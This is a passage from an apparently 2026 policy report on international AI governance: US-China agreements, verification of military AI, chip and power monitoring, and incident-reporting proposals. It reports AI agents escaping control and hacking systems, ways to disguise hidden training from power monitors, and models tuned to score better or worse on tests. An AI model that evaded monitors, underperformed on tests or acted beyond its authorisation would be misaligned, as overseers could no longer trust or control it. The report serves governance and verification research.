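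The summit in Washington followed a few days later. CBS News reports that both governments' written statements record an agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

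The US and China have not said publicly what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-run attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a health portal but damaged nothing, a government would have to report it under Triolo's version but might not under Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents to it.

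The November 2026 understanding is much less certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, which would leave out most individual strikes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

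China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's official news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. China's account fits Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents discussed, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

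Even if Bessent is right, the understanding may require very little. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve a whole operation at once. People reviewed and approved the target at Minab, so that strike would have complied under either reading. Breaking into a power company's network may also not count as a major military operation, particularly if an intelligence service did it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

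It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December neither government seems to have announced that it had happened. They may have met quietly. China had said in late September that it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

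On the five tests, the agreements look like this:

| Agreement | Scope | Legal force | Membership | Checking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political, in writing | US and China | None | None demonstrated |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | AI incidents, still undefined | Political, in writing | US and China | None announced | No known use of the channel |
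| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | "Major" military operations, undefined | Spoken, on one official's account | US and China | None announced | Too early to judge |

### Can two powers contain tools that others can copy?

Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so the two governments could influence most new frontier models through a bilateral deal, without waiting for more than 190 others. If both required careful testing before release, defenders everywhere would have more time to fix the flaws that the next generation of models could exploit.

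The two powers can do little about models and tools that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and ARTEX. An agreement to stop publishing powerful weights would conflict with the open-source policy that Fu promoted at the Security Council. So the two powers could probably delay the spread of future tools, which would have some value, but they could not contain it for long.

The approach is even weaker for drones. Ukraine, Russia, Türkiye, Israel and Iran all make their own, often with ordinary commercial parts. None of them is a party to the understanding between Trump and Xi. An army that is losing ground is unlikely to switch off its automatic targeting just because two other countries have agreed that humans should decide.

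A bilateral channel also leaves out victims in other countries. Australia would not have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal any sooner if the United States and China had had a hotline. The United States could warn its allies separately, but a country with poor relations with both powers would depend on one of them choosing to warn it.

### Do bilateral deals lead to wider ones?

Agreements between major powers sometimes lead to global rules. Ireland persuaded the UN General Assembly in 1961 to call for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but negotiations made little progress until the United States and the Soviet Union settled their differences and presented identical draft treaties in Geneva in August 1967. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the following year and now has about 190 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built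 nuclear weapons, as did North Korea after leaving the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the nuclear treaty because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The United States and China have a similar common interest in stopping criminals and runaway AI agents, the subjects Bessent named in September. However, AI models are harder to keep from others because they can be copied by download, whereas making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

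New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, is the discouraging example. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor that included China, as Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Trump has wanted a three-way agreement since his first term. China has always refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

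When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they repeated that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same line in 1985. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

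The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries that did not have the bomb, whereas a successor to New START would have restrained China's own growing arsenal. This difference suggests that other countries are more likely to join the incident channel than the understanding on military AI. They would give up little by joining a system that warns them about runaway agents, and Australia already has a good reason to want one. Limits on targeting software would affect weapons that many armies are buying now, and any country that thinks it is behind could refuse them for the same reason China gives for refusing limits on warheads.

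## Whether compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China has explained how it would check the other's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement, was a large part of nuclear and chemical arms control, but it works much less well for software. The computers that run the software and the damage it does are easier to check than the software itself.

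### How inspectors checked missiles and chemicals

Nuclear verification usually starts with a declaration. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side told the other how many long-range missiles and bombers it had and where they were, and inspectors went to count them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how inspectors at certain missile plants kept watch around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. New START, which took effect in 2011, relied instead on up to 18 short-notice inspections a year by each side. The inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them.

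Sometimes a single measurement was enough to check compliance. The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, but the Soviet Union still made permitted missiles at a plant that had produced banned ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to chemical plants and has supervised the destruction of declared stockpiles. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none ever has. Inspectors do miss things, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 before inspectors did.

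All these methods depend on physical objects. If inspectors watch a crew cut a missile in half, the country needs a factory to replace it. But inspectors who watch an official delete a hacking tool can't tell whether copies remain on other computers in the country. An army can also change a drone's software an hour after the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of a file, can show inspectors whether anyone has altered approved software, but not what is running on a drone they haven't inspected.

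### What inspections give away

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that limits them, but they rarely make one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an enemy attack. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, there is no deal, even when both would benefit from one. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could open its territory to inspectors until nobody had any doubts.

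Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed his weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and Washington concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war could have been avoided if inspections had not also threatened his security. That is a strong claim about a single cause, but they have good evidence that he feared the inspectors for reasons other than the weapons.

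Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed "the bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy put it. The great powers still limited battleships, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. The INF Treaty succeeded after the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time because it realised that it could not accept them itself.

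*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, explains why the problem is worse for some technologies. It depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals a great deal about other things. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the technology is isolated enough for inspectors to learn little else. Warships are part of a much larger navy and shipping industry, but they are easy to tell from cargo vessels, so inspectors don't have to look closely.

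Vaynman and Volpe call the group of technologies with both problems the "dead zone". They studied 24 technologies and placed cyber weapons and recent drones in this group. States have considered limits on both but haven't agreed on any. The pattern is persuasive, but it rests on only five cases in the dead zone, and one of them, biological weapons, did produce a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is most of what AI does in a weapon system. Their forecast of "insurmountable challenges" for controlling AI therefore extends their theory beyond the cases they studied.

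### Cyber tools and weapon software

Cyber tools do very badly under both theories. Because defenders also use frameworks like ARTEX, an inspector who found one on a government computer could not tell whether its owner meant to attack or defend. The same computer might also show which foreign networks the government had already entered. Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a cyber tool can destroy its value. If an attack depends on a flaw that nobody else knows about, the inspectors' government can repair the flaw or exploit it first.

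Weapon software gives inspectors more physical evidence because it has to run on a weapon. They can count drones, watch a demonstration and examine wreckage. But they can't tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for an operator's approval, and changing one setting may be enough to remove that requirement. To be confident, they would need to study the code and training data, which would also reveal what the drone fails to recognise.

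Some autonomous weapons overlap with civilian products more than others. Few companies need software that finds artillery, but many sell drones that can follow a person. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would therefore be harder to check than a limit on weapons that seek out tanks, even though the humanitarian case for the ban is stronger.

### A worked example

Whether a state complies can depend on the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 from cheating, whether or not anyone notices, and loses 40 if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating yields 10 − 40*p* on average, compared with zero for complying. The state therefore complies only if *p* is above 25 per cent.

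If detection falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 2, so cheating is worth 8. Anyone who wants the state to comply has to change one of three terms:

| Remedy | Term it changes | Level needed, if the other terms stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, sensors, protection for whistleblowers | Chance of detection | Above 25%, instead of 5% |
| Sanctions, or loss of benefits from the agreement | Loss if caught | Above 200, instead of 40 |
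| Better defences | Gain from cheating | Below 2, instead of 10 |

Increasing the loss fivefold is probably unrealistic against the United States, China or Russia. Better defences are more promising in cyberspace, and a government can build them without anyone else's consent. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the reward for complying multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected must be at least as large as the temptation to cheat. An agreement can therefore last with weaker monitoring if it gives a state more to lose.

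False alarms make compliance less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time, it loses 2 on average by complying, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 30 per cent. Inspections that strict may also expose secrets the state values more than the whole agreement, and it will then refuse them.

The longer a violation lasts, the more likely inspectors usually are to discover it. If a state runs a 5 per cent risk of discovery each year, the cumulative chance passes 25 per cent in the sixth year. A navy secretly building battleships would have had to worry about this growing risk, but someone who copies a hacking tool in an afternoon does not.

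### AI chips and data centres

Most recent technical work on verification concerns chips, because they are the most physical part of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Together these would have to show that declared chips are being used as their owner says and that nobody has hidden any others. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do this for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

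Researchers have since made progress on the sensors. When a large cluster trains a model, its chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing. The power data were simulated, so a real data centre may be harder to monitor.

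A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported an experiment on a real chip. A probe recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work, and software then flagged later readings that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the experiment used only one chip, training a very small model. If the operator had corrupted the original recording, the monitor could have missed hidden training without any sign of failure.

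These detection rates are far above the 25 per cent in the example, but they are for training. An automated cyberattack or a drone strike uses a model that has already been trained. Kimpson's experiment counted running a finished model as permitted work, so the monitor would probably have classified a model breaking into a hospital as normal activity. Power sensors could help to enforce a limit on creating dangerous models, but they would reveal very little about how people use those models.

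A record of network traffic would be more useful for catching attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips for later checking. Inspectors might then find evidence of an intrusion launched from a declared data centre. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers, which a sensible attacker would use.

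*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under one proposed set of restrictions. Intelligence agencies that track money and purchases have a reasonable chance of noticing a project that expensive, but almost no chance of noticing a government that downloads a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Small computers are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking and monitoring chips, does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which a drone unit could use to retrain its recognition software.

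### Models before release

Governments could also test what a model can do before its developer releases it, as Britain's AISI does with simulated networks. Under an agreement between rivals, foreign inspectors would also have to know that the model they tested was the one in use, and the developer would have to know that the inspectors could not steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest building small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure and use to analyse sensitive material without taking it away. Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet.

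Even a perfectly secure test has limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that AISI has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Rewording a prompt can greatly change the result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous use. A high score can also mislead, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Hacking tests are better in this respect, because breaking into a realistic network is close to carrying out a real attack.

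Testing before release would miss models that armies never release and changes that users make afterwards, including the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. Such testing is therefore more useful for slowing the spread of hacking ability to criminals than for checking what a major power's armed forces can do. For targeting software, it is unclear which test results should cause alarm, because many of the same skills have ordinary commercial uses.

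### Records of how a weapon was used

A targeting system can keep a record of each attack, including the software version, the proposed target, the person who approved it and how long they took to decide. Investigators could then compare the record with what happened. States have shared sensitive technical records before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites START I, under which the parties exchanged almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back.

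*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use secure hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. They would not have to hand over the code, so this is one of the few ideas that directly address Coe and Vaynman's problem. But the proof would cover only drones with that hardware, so an army could show those to inspectors and send others to the front.

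Records also depend on the army that keeps them. Digital signatures can show whether someone has changed an entry, but not what an officer was thinking. At Minab, a record would have shown that several groups of people had reviewed the target, as any rule on human control would require. The timing of approvals might be more informative. If one officer approved 400 targets in an hour, it would be hard to argue that anyone had considered them properly.

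Armies will not want rivals to see such records during a war. They might accept handing them over a year or two later, once the software and tactics had changed. Investigators would then learn about a violation too late to stop it, but perhaps in time to punish those responsible.

### Attribution as verification

Vaynman and Volpe think that where a technology is in the dead zone, states may do better to regulate behaviour and watch its effects than to limit what others possess. For cyberattacks, this makes attribution (establishing who was responsible) a form of verification. The evidence comes mainly from the victim's computers and from intelligence, so the accused state doesn't have to admit inspectors.

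The accuser then becomes the one that needs secrecy. A government that explains how it identified an attacker may reveal a spy or a compromised network, and lose its ability to detect the next attack. If it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to take its word.

The worked example shows why this weakness is serious. The attacker loses 40 only if someone notices the attack, identifies the state behind it and convinces other countries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chances of these steps are 80, 50 and 50 per cent. The combined chance is then 20 per cent, which is too low to deter the attack. If the chance of convincing others rose to 65 per cent, the combined chance would be 26 per cent and the state would comply. A trusted international body might achieve that without better technical evidence.

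AI affects the three steps differently. Noisy attack frameworks make the first step easier, while malware that keeps changing makes the second harder. The FBI could tell which models attackers most often used with ARTEX, but that did not establish who had breached the US government systems.

Investigators attributing an attack also struggle to establish how much of it AI carried out. Britain based its claim that the DWP attack was AI-enabled largely on the attack's speed and nature. This is a good reason to base rules on the target and the damage, since it is much easier to establish that a hospital lost its records than whether a person approved each step.

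Similar evidence exists for weapons, such as the video of the American missile at Minab. But a crater does not show whether a person chose the target, so physical evidence is better for checking compliance with a ban on attacking schools than with a ban on autonomous attacks. Watching for effects also misses attacks that nobody notices, including intrusions that give an enemy access to a power grid for later use. It also detects violations only after they have harmed someone.

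### Agreements without inspectors

Some agreements have survived with weak verification or none, which is the strongest argument against delaying rules on AI until monitoring is perfect. Verification also can't create an agreement that nobody wants. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before they can seriously consider how to enforce it.

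The Biological Weapons Convention is the less encouraging example. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union's secret programme came to light only through defectors. One of the most important, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 17 years after the convention opened for signature. Negotiators later tried to add a system of checks, but the United States rejected it, partly to protect companies' confidential information. The Soviet government's efforts to hide the programme suggest that it expected consequences if others found out, but the chance of discovery was small, and those consequences were evidently not serious enough to deter it.

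The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held up much better, although no inspectors check for them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute agreements on lasers partly to the fact that military versions are relatively easy to tell from civilian ones, so states can rely on their own intelligence. Armies also gave up very little, which probably matters more. They have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and the ban still allows most military lasers. In the worked example, reducing the gain from cheating from 10 to 1 would lower the break-even chance of detection to 2.5 per cent.

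Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can take some hope from this, but the comparison has limits. Doctors could recognise an unusual pattern of laser injuries, whereas a wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a drone with an operator. An army short of operators or facing heavy radio jamming might also gain a lot by breaking the ban.

A duty to report accidental intrusions by AI agents is closer to the laser ban. A company or government that hides such an accident mostly spares itself embarrassment and some legal trouble, and it has to hope that the victim never finds the traces and none of its own engineers talks. Even modest protection for whistleblowers could make reporting the safer choice.

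## Agreements and institutions proposed to close the gap

Some proposed agreements would ban certain weapons, create an international inspectorate or limit the training of the most capable models. Among the more modest proposals is a duty to report runaway AI agents. Hardly any proposal covers both cyberattacks and weapons, and several exclude armed forces.

### A protocol on autonomous weapons

The proposal with the most government support is the binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons that Brazil and six other states wanted to start negotiating in November 2026. If the experts recommend one by 2028, the 128 parties would still have to adopt it by consensus. Each government would then decide whether to accept it, and the protocol would take effect six months after the twentieth acceptance. Russia could allow the protocol to be adopted without joining it, so the consensus rule is slightly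 less of an obstacle than it looks.

Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes a two-part treaty that campaigners and the ICRC want. The first part would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The second would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. The treaty would go further than the September elements in legal force, and also in scope, because existing law doesn't specifically forbid a machine to attack soldiers without a human decision.

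Many people doubt that the CCW can produce such a text. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The wording of the mandates partly supports him. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the 2021 review conference told the experts to "elaborate" possible measures and gave them ten days the following year. Five years later, they are to "elaborate" an instrument. That is progress, though slow, and Nakamitsu says the path to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed".

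At the 2021 conference, the United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch opposed such voluntary measures because it thought they would lead to widespread use of the weapons. Portugal's idea looks better now, because if experts had started on the compendium in 2022, governments might not have run out of time in 2026 to settle when a software update needs a new legal review.

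### The landmine route

If the Geneva talks fail again, supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process in 2021, and the Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to be ready for one.

Their model is the landmine ban. A CCW conference in 1996 tightened the rules on mines but did not prohibit them. That October, Canada challenged other governments to return to Ottawa to sign a full ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and willing governments revised it at meetings where no single country could block it. The United States joined the last round, asked for exceptions and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 governments signed.

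The UN General Assembly could also host the talks. It includes dozens of countries that have not joined the CCW, and officials from 96 countries came to its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, may be the most useful precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its sponsors then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. If one state blocks a protocol in 2028, the others could also take the draft to the General Assembly, and all the major powers would have helped to write it.

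A treaty made this way would have strong legal force but weak membership. Diplomats warned in 2021 that it would be of little use for dozens of countries to ban weapons they didn't make (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). Voting records suggest they were right to worry, because six countries that make military drones did not support the first General Assembly committee resolution on the subject in 2023. Russia and India voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye abstained, while 164 states voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

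Campaigners reply that a ban can also put pressure on countries that stay outside it. Cluster munitions provide some evidence for this. The United States never joined the treaty banning them, but Textron, the last US manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 after orders fell and banks and investors grew wary of them. But the United States still had old stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Autonomous targeting is a harder case, because many armies considered cluster bombs replaceable but expect to depend on autonomous drones.

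For now, supporters of a ban would probably gain more from preparing this route than from taking it. If reluctant governments believe the others will leave the Geneva talks, they have a reason to accept a decent text there, where they can at least influence the wording.

### Red lines for cyber agents

No government seems to have proposed a detailed ban on autonomous cyber agents. The closest proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The organisers' examples include the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, and they wanted binding limits by the end of 2026, enforced by an independent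 body. Governments have not agreed to any such limits, with less than a month left before that deadline.

A ban would first have to define what it prohibits. States might promise never to release an agent that can choose its own targets among another country's power, water or health systems, and to keep a way of stopping any agent they do use. They would write these promises into national law and military orders. Victims would investigate suspected violations as they investigate other cyberattacks. A rule on release would cover more than the 2015 norm, because it would clearly apply to a government that lost control of a badly tested agent.

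Dubber and Lazar, who describe the danger of such agents in the most detail, think a ban would fail. Cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and they give small countries unusual leverage. Code also leaks, as it did when the Shadow Brokers group published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which soon spread to criminals. Dubber and Lazar conclude that a ban would not affect rogue states and criminals, the actors most willing to take risks, and might make defenders complacent.

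The worry about complacency is the weakest part of this argument. Hospitals and power companies would still face ordinary ransomware every week, so they would have good reason to keep up their defences. The rest is persuasive against a ban on possessing cyber agents, but less so against a ban on releasing one that its owner can't recall. States have a selfish reason to obey the second ban. NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russian military intelligence, also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

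Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* said in 2025 that American opposition made the appeal unlikely to change much, and so far it has changed little.

Dubber and Lazar favour containment over prohibition. They want governments to keep cyber agents away from proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. They want researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models or code that can run whole attacks because, as with ARTEX, a developer can withdraw the code but not the copies. They also want defenders to build tools that spot unusual behaviour in a power station's control systems, and decoy networks where they can lure and study an escaped agent. Cloud and telecommunications companies would watch for signs that an agent was copying itself.

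Finally, operators should divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the electricity grid, and keep manual controls and paper records. Dubber and Lazar admit that much of this is old advice that operators have neglected, often because of the cost. Almost all of these proposals make existing rules more effective without changing their legal force, and a government can start on them on its own. Only the promise about proxies would clearly benefit from an agreement.

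### Incident reports and testing standards

Four people from outside government briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, and all of them wanted more openness about incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records, called traces, of what an agent did.

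Under such a duty, OpenAI would have told the US government about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal as soon as it noticed. A day would be a realistic limit, since Britain's planned cyber law would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. American officials could then have used the UN's directory of contacts to warn Australia, whose engineers could have looked for damage and repaired the weakness. Instead, Australia heard nothing for about three months. The trace would later go to a shared archive. The duty would extend the rules to accidents in tests.

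Full traces could also teach attackers, not just defenders. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack lists about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Companies could reduce this risk by removing working attack code from the traces and sharing them only after victims have fixed the weaknesses.

Companies may keep quiet if a report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Aviation deals with a similar problem through international rules under which accident investigations aim to prevent future accidents and courts decide blame separately. An AI reporting system could work the same way, although this conflicts somewhat with the American wish to hold developers liable for what their agents do.

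The most encouraging precedent is the response to the Chernobyl disaster. In April 1986, the Soviet Union announced the accident only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. By September, states had agreed on a convention that requires its parties to warn others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the arms race. The convention doesn't require warnings about accidents with nuclear weapons, but it invites them, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would give them. Armed forces might accept a similar arrangement for AI agents. No government will report its spies' operations, but a government that had lost control of a military AI agent would have good reason to say so before another state retaliated.

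Shared testing standards would make such warnings easier to interpret. Altman and Amodei both asked for them, and Britain's AISI is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. For hacking, a standard would have to specify the practice network, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards are on. Two countries could then tell whether they were worried about the same level of ability. Developers could train their models to look better or worse on a published test, so the testers would have to keep some tasks secret. The standards would be of limited help with military models, because armies don't have to submit them for testing.

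### Weaknesses in encryption

Altman also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses. Sharing them already works fairly well for most software. Whoever finds a flaw tells the company that makes the product, often gives it about 90 days to release a fix, and then publishes the flaw. Flaws in encryption methods are much harder to handle because no single company can fix them. Banks, armies and hospitals in nearly every country rely on the same few methods, and replacing one can take years.

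Suppose an AI company found a way to break one of these methods and told only its own government. The company would have good reasons for secrecy, because criminals could use a published attack long before hospitals had replaced their systems. But one government would then know about a weakness that affected all the others. If the company was American, the NSA would probably want a say, and its job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Other countries also remember that documents leaked in 2013 suggested the agency had planted a weakness in a standard for generating random numbers.

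Secrecy might not last long either, because another laboratory could find the same weakness. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If cryptography follows the same pattern, the time left to replace a broken method would probably be closer to a year than a decade.

An international channel would therefore have to warn people without explaining the attack. A company could prove it had found an attack by solving a public challenge, such as forging a signature that a group of independent cryptographers had chosen. Standards bodies in several countries would then advise everyone to stop using the affected method by a certain date, and the company would publish the details afterwards. Attackers would learn from the warning where to look, but they would still have to find the attack.

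The US government might prefer to keep such a weakness secret and exploit it, but American banks and armed forces use the same encryption, and Chinese laboratories may find the flaw next. A working channel would make the existing norm on reporting vulnerabilities much more effective. The channel could begin among allies, but if it warned only them, most of the world's hospitals would remain exposed.

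### Inspectors, licences and thresholds

Ho and colleagues modelled their four institutions on existing ones. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of this for civilian uses. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, as CERN does in particle physics. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

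The Collaborative might help a country like Kiribati more than any treaty would if it supplied AI that finds flaws in the government's own systems. But Ho and colleagues point out that the same models could be used to cause harm, and that poor countries lack many of the other things they would need to use them. Ho and colleagues also expect the Safety Project to have trouble getting access to companies' models, and wonder whether it would draw safety researchers away from those companies.

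Most recent proposals resemble the fourth institution. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal to make testing mandatory, share incident reports and explore a new international institution (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain ability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

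An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would improve checks on commercial laboratories but might never enter an American or Chinese military data centre. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, its inspectors check the declarations, and its board can report a violation to the Security Council. In the five recognised nuclear powers, inspectors see only the civilian sites those governments offer. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present work, so states could create an AI agency before they agree on what it should enforce.

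*Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining an international AI agency with a non-proliferation treaty, national laws and an alliance led by the United States. Developers would report training runs larger than any before, a threshold Belfield set at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and government institutes would test the resulting models for dangers such as help with cyber weapons. Bengio similarly argued to the Security Council that the most advanced AI should be licensed. He said AI companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but have "no convincing technical solutions".

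More than 20 leaders backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal isn't binding and specifies no thresholds. The appeal also doesn't mention military use, which may explain why Türkiye could sign it in the same month it entered reservations about autonomous weapons in Geneva.

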